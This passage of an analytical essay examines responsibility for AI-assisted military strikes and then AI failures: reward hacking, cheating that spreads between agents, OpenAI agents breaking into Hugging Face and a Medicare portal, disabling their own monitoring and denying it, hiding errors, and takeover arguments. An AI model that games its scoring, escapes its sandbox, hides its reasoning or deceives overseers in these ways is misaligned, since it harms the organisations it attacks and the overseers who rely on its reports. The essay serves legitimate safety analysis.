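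Nothing published so far shows that the AI chose the school on its own. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses this, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that humans kept the final decision on what to attack. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people and old data. Reviewers who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

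In officials' later accounts of the inquiry, AI played a larger part. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some military staff expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence. This looks like an unusual form of automation bias, because they trusted the software to do a check it may never have performed. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame.

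Careful people with the same software would have prevented the strike, because they would have compared the old record with recent images. Whether a better-behaved system would also have prevented it depends on what Maven was supposed to do. If the military had bought it just to assemble what was in the databases, it did that, and Minab was purely a stewardship failure. If Maven was also supposed to check for outdated intelligence, both the people and the software failed. After the attack, Palantir built tools that look for signs that a target should be taken off the list. This shows that software could have helped, but not that Palantir had promised such help earlier. In either case, the military should have known what its software checked.

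By mid-October the Pentagon had not published the inquiry, so the account of the errors still rests on anonymous officials. Pentagon leaders intended to hold the inquiry back until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

Another error in the same war ended better. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship because they thought it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. This happened in the spring, though Live Science dates it to September, when CNN reported it.

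An analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii gave a chatbot secret intelligence and details from a ship's cargo list. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components, and the analyst used AI again to write up the finding, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and called off the operation.

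The false report was a failure of both the chatbot and the analyst, because a more accurate chatbot would have prevented it, and so would an analyst who checked the cargo list. The intelligence report was polished, so later readers could not see how weak its basis was. Someone caught the mistake because a boarding takes time to arrange. A missile strike planned at the pace of the first day in Iran would have left less time to catch it.

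### Does autonomy leave nobody responsible?

People made the decisive errors in Kabul and Minab, so there is someone to hold responsible. Some philosophers think this will change as weapons become more autonomous.

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible for defects and the operator for using it against the instructions. But if a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither may be able to foresee what it will do. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm they do.

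In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied this to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, for reasons of its own and not because of a simple malfunction. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could act unpredictably. The officer who sent it neither ordered the attack nor could have stopped it. Nothing we could do to the machine would count as punishment. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for each wrongful death, and concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

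The usual reply is that a commander is responsible for the decision to launch. An officer who fires artillery into thick fog doesn't know whom the shells will hit, but that ignorance makes the officer more blameworthy. Likewise, a commander who releases a weapon without good evidence of how it behaves risks other people's lives. International law already applies a similar idea to soldiers. A commander can be guilty of crimes by his soldiers that he had reason to expect and failed to prevent. A manufacturer that hides a known defect is also to blame.

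This reply works for careless launches, which are stewardship failures. It doesn't cover cases where the makers tested a weapon thoroughly and a commander used it as instructed, but it still did something nobody had reason to expect. That would be an inherent failure, and Sparrow is right that no individual would deserve punishment for it. But the law can still require compensation. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would pay for serious harm from its autonomous weapons even if no person was at fault.

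A gap in blame is also probably not enough to rule out a weapon. Suppose human crews would wrongly kill ten civilians in a battle and an autonomous weapon would wrongly kill two. Choosing the crews so that someone could answer for the deaths would mean eight more civilians killed. Nobody has reliable figures like these for any real autonomous weapon, so this argument can't yet justify using one. But Sparrow's argument would rule the weapon out even if such figures existed.

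People often escape responsibility even when no autonomous system is involved. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody for the Kabul strike, although people had chosen the target and fired the missile.

American courts have protected manufacturers too. In 1988 the cruiser Vincennes, which carried the Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the US government and several companies involved in making Aegis, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 1992, largely because the law bars such claims when they arise from combat. Anyone who proposes to fill the responsibility gap by holding manufacturers responsible has to explain how victims could win despite rulings like this.

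In *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, Bächle and Bareis put more of the blame on the technology. They argue that autonomy lets armies divide violence into steps, such as identifying, tracking and attacking an enemy, that no longer need a person. Minab shows how dividing the work can weaken responsibility even when people remain involved. One analyst recorded the change, others maintained the database, planners trusted the software, and a commander approved the result. But much of that division comes from military bureaucracy and old computers. Bächle and Bareis also acknowledge that the same technologies can serve medicine and education, so "inherently violent" is too strong.

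### When the nearest person gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish warns of the opposite problem, in which the wrong person takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the system and the organisation behind it. The operator is the last person to touch the controls, so the mistake is easy to see, even if the designers left that person little real power to prevent it.

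Elish's examples include the operators at Three Mile Island, and the aftermath of the 2018 Uber crash also fits her argument. Prosecutors in Arizona decided not to charge the company, whose engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake. They charged the driver who was supposed to be supervising the car, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had not been watching the road, so the blame was partly deserved. But by Elish's reasoning, the engineers' part in the crash should not be overlooked just because the driver's is more obvious.

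The Patriot crew was in a worse position than the driver. Blaming the crew for shooting down the Tornado would punish three or four people for a classification rule, a training course and a missing radio link, none of which originated with them. It would also leave the next crew to face the same alarm with the same instructions.

Blame can also shift from people to the machine. Saying that "the AI" attacked the school in Minab would excuse the officials who shortened the time for checking and reduced the staff who protect civilians. To find out who could have prevented such harm, an investigator needs records of what the machine displayed, how much time the operator had, and whether the operator could realistically have refused.

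### What existing controls can do

The laws of war apply to any weapon, whoever or whatever guides it. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain, and must take feasible precautions, including checking the target. These duties fall on people and states, so an army can't escape them by leaving a decision to software.

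The laws of war don't forbid every fatal mistake. A commander who reasonably relies on wrong information may have acted lawfully, so much depends on how hard the attacker tried to check. According to Just Security, the block in Minab also contained buildings used by the Guards' navy, which were lawful targets, so the dispute is over the school. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was indiscriminate and a war crime, but its finding is not binding. In the Kabul case, an American general reviewed the conduct of his own country's forces and found no violation. The rule on precautions is fairly clear, but usually no independent authority can compel an army to show how it chose a target.

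A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to review whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined that agreement but carries out reviews under its own policy. That policy also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons, and requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

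These reviews resemble drug approval, except that the army that wants the weapon usually reviews it and rarely publishes the result. A review could test how often a Harpy mistakes one radar for another. Software that must distinguish a fighter from a farmer in a place the testers have never seen is harder to test, and an update may change the results. A review of the Tomahawk would have revealed nothing about the target database that sent two of them to a school.

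Export rules limit who can obtain a weapon. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement that began in 1987, place their strictest export limits on missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Kargu-2 falls far below that threshold because it weighs only about seven kilograms, and hobbyists can buy many of the parts for a small attack drone. Even a binding UN embargo did not keep the Kargu-2 out of Libya. Export rules also do not prevent mistakes by a weapon's owner, such as those in Kabul and Minab, where American forces used American weapons.

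Governments have discussed special rules for autonomous weapons at the UN for 13 years. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. That month they decided to start drafting rules, but left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined it. More states might accept a nonbinding text, but victims could not enforce it. Governments could also negotiate a treaty outside the UN talks, as they did for landmines, which are a crude kind of autonomous weapon because the victim's weight sets them off. After UN talks in the 1990s produced only weak limits on mines, Canada and other governments negotiated a complete ban separately in 1997. More than 160 states joined, but the United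 States, Russia and China did not. Five members near Russia have since left because they fear an invasion. A strict treaty on autonomous weapons might also lack the states that build most of them.

The drafters will also have to decide which systems count as autonomous. Rules covering only weapons that select and attack a target without further human action would not have applied to the Kabul or Minab strikes, because people approved both. To prevent another strike like Minab, governments would also need rules for the software that proposes targets, and for how much time people must have to check a target before approving it.

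## Failures that arise in AI systems themselves

The missile that killed ten civilians in Kabul worked as its makers intended, but a trained AI model can cause harm that nobody designed or asked for. Sometimes this happens because training rewarded the wrong thing. In other cases, training rewarded the right thing, but the model applies what it learned in a setting where doing so causes harm.

### When the score differs from the goal

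OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a well-known example of reward hacking from about a decade ago. A program learned to play a boat-racing game by trial and error. It earned rewards by hitting targets along the course, so it hit the same few over and over and never finished the race.

The same thing can happen when a company trains a model to do useful work, such as writing programs that read invoices. Suppose an automatic check runs each program on ten sample invoices and scores it by the share it reads correctly. A program that actually reads the invoices gets 70% right, both in the sample and in real use. A program that just contains the ten expected answers scores 100% but can't read any other invoice.

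At first, the model writes such a program in one attempt in 100. Suppose, to simplify, that each round of training makes honest attempts and cheats more common in proportion to their scores. The odds of a cheat then grow by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, each round.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that cheat | Average score | Real invoices read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 70% | 69% |
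| 10 | 26% | 78% | 52% |
| 20 | 93% | 98% | 5% |

Someone who watched only the score would think the model was getting better, while its programs were becoming almost useless.

A better check can reverse this. If cheats that are caught earn zero, cheating earns less on average than honest work once the check catches more than 30% of them. But on a harder task, where honest programs read only one invoice in ten, the check would have to catch more than 90%. If the task is impossible, honest work earns nothing, and cheating earns more even if it rarely succeeds. The developer can avoid this only by catching every cheat or by giving credit for reporting that the task is impossible.

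The American standards agency NIST notes that as developers increasingly train models on scored tasks, especially in software, they have begun to see models exploit loopholes in the scoring. Developers look for these loopholes and close them, but a more capable model can find ones they missed. OpenAI found that an agent asked to recreate a software package had instead obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high score.

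### When behaviour carries over to the wrong setting

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level. The program learned to reach the coin, but when the researchers moved it, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. The score correctly rewarded only getting the coin. But in training, running right had earned as much as looking for the coin, so the score did not favour the behaviour the researchers wanted.

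OpenAI thinks a similar carry-over contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. It trains some models to divide work among several agents, which communicate through a messaging tool. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool found other ways to pass messages, although they had separate tasks and OpenAI meant them to work alone.

To fix the program in the coin game, the researchers would have had to put the coin in many different places during training, because a better check would not have helped. Varying the training in this way is easy in a game but much harder for a general-purpose agent. The two causes can also combine. In several experiments, a model that learned to cheat on one kind of task then cheated on unrelated ones.

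### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's behaviour can also change a great deal while its weights stay the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, registered the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

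Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test was faulty, so a correct program could not pass it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed one test or reported the fault.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' programs, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating program labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest programs.

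The teammate's example and a careless sentence from the people in charge both raised the cheating rate above 7%. The sentence, in the team instructions, said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated (44%) with no cheat to copy. In a later experiment on the same model, adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

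Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. This is probably partly because agents can learn how to get past the faulty test even from a rejected cheat. Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest agent had warned the team, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted.

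Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These results come from one kind of programming problem, and mostly from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The effect may not last long. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But the rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

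People who test agents one at a time would miss this danger, just as engineers who test each part of a reactor separately can miss what the parts do together. Vaid suggests that a system should accept a program only after it passes tests the agents can't see. People can take this precaution without knowing how to train a more honest model. A better model would also help, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

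### How much the choice of model matters

On 1 December the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI risks that includes a test of reward hacking. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the rates for several models over 25 scenarios. In November, Anthropic compared only its own models, using more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by breaking out of that environment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used files or credentials from outside the environment.

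| Test | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan: cheating on a task | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| | Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |
| Anthropic: using things outside the test environment | Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

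The highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test is almost 80 times the lowest. The rates would be much closer together if training inevitably produced a certain amount of cheating, so developers' choices almost certainly account for much of the difference. Some of it may be due to ability, because there are more tasks that a weaker model can't do honestly. The ranking is also based on 25 scenarios and may not hold elsewhere. Vaid mentions another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

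Anthropic's figures are better evidence on this point because one company gave the same test to its successive models. The rate for its Mythos models fell from 39% to 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 expressed more suspicion that it was being tested than earlier models did, so some of the fall may reflect evaluation awareness.

Differences in how often models cheat also affect what counts as reasonable care. When every model cheated often, a developer could say that nobody knew how to prevent it. That excuse is weaker for a company whose model cheats in half of its runs while a competitor's cheats in fewer than one in 100. It is still partly valid if the competitor keeps its training methods secret, which is a reason for governments to encourage companies to share them.

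Even the lowest cheating rates are too high to ignore. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day.

The British government's AI Security Institute found higher rates when it tested five earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that they ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%.

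### The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare

OpenAI's agents provide the hardest cases for distinguishing human failures from failures of AI systems. In July 2026 the company was measuring how well several models, some of them unreleased, could attack software inside a closed environment. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, and then a way to reach the internet. They looked for answers on other companies' systems and broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that took part in the unauthorised exchange of messages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

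Many of these agents had already got the right answers by cheating. They had also found a public description of the test that said the scoring program would check how a contestant reached the answer. So they kept attacking for days to make the cheats look acceptable. OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, and the extra effort did not raise their scores.

In the Medicare case, an internal OpenAI agent was working on a harmless request on 19 June, researching public spending on medicine for a test. It failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent broke in. It obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Australia's deputy prime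 minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Each case involves the agents' conduct, how OpenAI set up the test, and how long it took to tell the victims. The two-way test gives a different result for each.

A better-behaved system would have prevented both break-ins. Some agents in the July test read the messages, described the attack in their written reasoning as unethical, and took no part. More careful testers could have contained the other agents but not changed their behaviour. That behaviour looks like a failure inherent in the AI system, unless more careful training would have improved it. OpenAI found afterwards that during one training run the model had increasingly probed parts of the system it was not supposed to use, and that training had reinforced this. A developer watching for such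 probing could have noticed it earlier and changed the tasks. But no developer has yet shown that it can remove such behaviour completely.

The test set-up was largely a stewardship failure. OpenAI already had a system that monitors what models write as they reason, and used it on much of its other internal work but not on this test. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams had also noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related fault in early July did not know how serious this was.

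Some of the gaps in the test environment's security are excusable. Testers have good reason to remove some safeguards when they want to know what a model can do, and the agents used software flaws that nobody had known about. Neither point excuses OpenAI's failure to monitor the environment.

The delay in telling the victims was entirely a stewardship failure, because a better-behaved agent could not have made OpenAI notify them sooner. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, and on 21 July the company said its models were responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had broken into another company until Hugging Face announced the attack.

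The Medicare delay was longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that the Australian government gave to parliament.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | at least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office learning of it | 9 days |

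Better monitoring would have shortened the first stage, and a legal deadline for reporting would have shortened the second. OpenAI attributed the second stage to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The third was partly the government's fault. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for the public to report security problems, and the agency didn't read the message until the next day. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also wants to know why the government's own systems never detected the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

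### What 19 published cases can show

By mid-October, OpenAI's public list of incidents contained 19 cases. *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (Financiarul) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI identified or published them only months later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company classed two of the latest four as "critical".

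In one of the critical cases, an agent looking for public information got into an organisation's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of unpublished data. In the other, a government website refused an agent's request for data on hospital beds, and the agent kept trying until it got around the controls. A separate AI model grading the answers marked some of them as correct and did not consistently report how the agent had obtained the data.

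Reward hacking can become more common without anyone choosing it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in September that OpenAI's agents had probably been rewarded for successful cheating, because a scoring program that doesn't detect a cheat rewards it like any other success.

Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, describes other cases that did not involve breaking into anything. One model wrote itself notes to hide errors from users. Another made up figures it needed but could not find. In another case, a model solved a problem correctly, then put its own file on the internet so that it could cite a web page as the source.

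ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports OpenAI's warning that its published cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs. The cases also can't show which company has the worst models, since a company that searches harder will find more of them. A rule that punished companies for reporting more cases would give them a reason to stop looking.

Anthropic has published figures that come closer to a rate. After finding that its models had broken into real systems during tests, it searched about 481 million records of its models' work for signs of internet access. An AI model then examined the 9.2 million records that looked suspicious. Anthropic found four incidents in all, and nothing else as serious. Such break-ins were therefore very rare in its records, but in most of the recorded work the model probably had little reason or opportunity to attack anyone.

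### Misalignment, persistence or negligence

People disagree about what the OpenAI cases show. After the Hugging Face break-in, some security specialists said the model had only done what the testers asked, since they had set it to attack software, but OpenAI calls the agents' conduct misaligned. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

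On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agent tried too hard to finish a legitimate job, but also said it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

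Over-persistence and misalignment can look the same from outside, because either can lead an agent to break a rule. The agent's behavior when circumstances change is better evidence of which one is present.

| Change in circumstances | An over-persistent agent | An agent with an unintended aim |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes clear that a step is forbidden | Stops | Continues, or finds another way to take the step |
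| The agent has finished its job | Stops | May continue |
| Someone asks what it did | Gives a full account | May leave out or deny what it did |

Anthropic ran the first of these comparisons on its own incidents. In each incident, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the model connected. In July the company said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed their targets were simulated. Its researchers later restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence the models saw.

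The results differed by model. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that it assumed was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which is consistent with over-persistence. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. Anthropic now calls the incidents misalignment and says it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

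The "benign" explanation does not fit some of OpenAI's cases well. One agent knew it had no permission to use the internet, found a way to do so, and kept developing that method after it had another way to answer the question and even after the task was over. The agent that downloaded 147,451 rows did not tell its evaluators. In the Hugging Face case, one agent wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised, paused, and then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. It may have been seeking permission more than trying to break a rule, but the other agent had no authority to give permission. Restarting the July agents and telling them clearly that Hugging Face was off limits would help to show how many were merely confused.

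Negligence is compatible with either of the other explanations. One can test for it by running the same model with precautions the company already had. OpenAI did this and found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT can make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This strongly supports the charge of negligence. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* adds further support, citing people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed the attack only well after others had contained it.

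The same result does not rule out a fault in the model itself. Suppose a model attacked other systems in 20% of runs without safeguards and in 0.2% with them. In 10,000 runs with safeguards, it would still attack about 20 times. The Hugging Face break-in involved both misalignment and negligence, and a company that corrected only the negligence would depend on its safeguards never failing.

### What training can repair

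Developers can train models to behave better, with some encouraging results. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 did so in about 30%. Anthropic could not trace the original behaviour to a single cause. But it found that training a model on more exercises in good conduct made it less likely to misread evidence in its own favour, even on a test it had not trained on.

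Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied which kinds of training improve a model's behaviour in new situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Although giving advice is quite different from acting, this reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well, and on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. When the researchers instead trained a model on cases much like the test, its test score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not. The model had apparently learned to handle that type of case without becoming more trustworthy in general.

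Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic in December. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed only that some training can carry over to a very different situation.

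Punishing bad behaviour can also backfire. Vaid describes an earlier experiment in which researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong pressure from training, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that no longer showed it. Anyone who relied on that reasoning to detect cheating would have thought the training had worked.

OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for help or stopping safely. In the invoice example, if an honest report that the task is impossible earned half marks, cheating would score higher on average only when the check missed more than half of the cheats. The company is also training agents to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

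These measures deal with failures developers have already seen. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its limits. It has since added such an exercise and expects that other gaps remain.

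## Whether AI differs in kind from earlier technologies

Anthropic wrote the hacking exercise it had been missing only after its models had broken into real systems. Most industries have learned to control their technology similarly, by fixing the problems that failures exposed. Some people who study AI think this approach will stop working once AI is capable enough, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody able to fix the problem.

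### The argument for a break with history

1. Earlier technologies did harm through human decisions, or through physical processes that people could learn to predict.
2. Societies learned to control those technologies through accidents they survived.
3. Advanced AI can pursue aims that nobody chose.
4. The first serious failure of such an AI may allow no second attempt.
5. Therefore, past success in controlling technology is weak evidence that people will control advanced AI.

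AI might still turn out to be controllable, but the good safety record of airliners is a poor reason to expect it.

The claim that earlier technologies depended only on human decisions and predictable physics has exceptions. In 1935, Australian scientists introduced around a hundred cane toads to Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads mostly ignored the beetles, poisoned native predators and spread across the north of the country, and by common estimates they now number more than 200 million. People did not choose how the toads would behave and have not managed to get rid of them. AI would therefore not be the first thing people released that behaved in its own way, but the toads give little reason to expect that it could be controlled.

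People have also controlled some dangers without first suffering a disaster. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith points out that humans sometimes get complex technical things right the first time, as with the moon landing. They do it by practising where less is at stake. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew the same type of lander to within about 15 kilometres of the moon's surface and came back. Carlsmith thinks the underlying worry about AI is that no rehearsal would be similar enough to the real thing.

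### Why a rehearsal might not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, give the strong form of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Their online supplement *A Closer Look at Before and After* distinguishes the period when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction ("Before") from the period when one or more AIs could kill everyone if they preferred to ("After"). Developers can test their safety methods only Before, but the methods have to work After.

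They compare this with choosing a dictator. Suppose you want to know whether your colleague Bob would abuse absolute power, so you let him play dictator of a small town, and he behaves well. But the test never gave Bob absolute power. He knew that the townspeople could still beat him up, and he had no army to send against parliament.

A developer could try to fool an AI into thinking it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the developer would be relying on a theory of how the AI thinks, and that nobody could check that theory in the real situation until it was too late.

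Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* adds examples from space flight. NASA's engineers could not visit the Viking 1 lander on Mars, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent one to improve how the lander used its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they permanently lost contact with the lander and could not send a correction. An AI company that plans to retrain any model that misbehaves would be in a similar position if the model learned to resist or deceive its trainers.

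The example also counts somewhat against Yudkowsky, because Viking 1 landed safely on the first attempt and worked for six years, although NASA had planned for 90 days. Yudkowsky answers that NASA's engineers understood their machines far better than AI developers understand theirs, and still lost another probe, Mars Observer, in 1993. His argument therefore depends on how much developers need to understand, which we can't learn from space probes.

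A Lawfare review of the book calls its thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The third question has produced the most useful disagreement.

### One shot, or many

In *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI safety researcher Boaz Barak replies that in reality there would be a long series of Bobs. One would do an intern's work, a later one would manage a team, and another might run a town. For the catastrophe to come as a surprise, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak expects failures to grow and to be visible well before they could kill everyone. If people ignored them, humanity would have had "many shots and missed them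 all".

Barak's critics in the same discussion accept that there will be warnings but doubt that the repairs will last. A developer can catch a model plotting, retrain it and improve the monitoring, but has only one chance to test the improved monitoring against a model that really could take over. One critic complained that companies already see growing failures and respond with one-off patches.

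The two sides disagree about whether the step to a model that could take over resembles earlier steps. Suppose a safety method that works on one generation of models has a 95% chance of working on the next, and that 20 generations separate today's models from one that could take over. If every failure were fatal, the chance of getting through all 20 would be 36%. But developers can repair failures they survive, so only the last step has to work the first time. If that step is like the others, its chance of success is 95%. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is nothing like the others. If the method has only a 20% chance of working there, 19 earlier successes don't help much.

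Nobody has measured any of these percentages. Both sides agree that there is some last step and that people can learn something before it. A commenter on *Irretrievability* also pointed out that the dispute is about how much those early lessons carry over, and that analogies can't settle it.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" because they think people and organisations can keep control of it, as they did of earlier technologies, without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough. A normal technology can still be a major one, and they count electricity as an example.

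Part of their case is that adoption takes time. American factories had access to electric power for nearly 40 years before it raised productivity much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A program sold to hospitals to detect sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

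Narayanan and Kapoor also think people often exaggerate how much depends on a model's aims. A company can limit an agent to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, and install an automatic cut-off. Because these measures are outside the model, they can work even if its aims are bad. If a robot stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly, its owner would stop using it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. For the remaining dangers, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, such as stronger computer security, which helps against both criminals and runaway agents.

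The paperclip robot example shows that a clumsy system would fail early, but a deceptive one might not. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and note that defenders have the advantage of being able to examine the inside of the system. This advantage is still limited, because people can read so little from a model's weights. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, although governments may have the strongest reasons to hand decisions to AI quickly in war.

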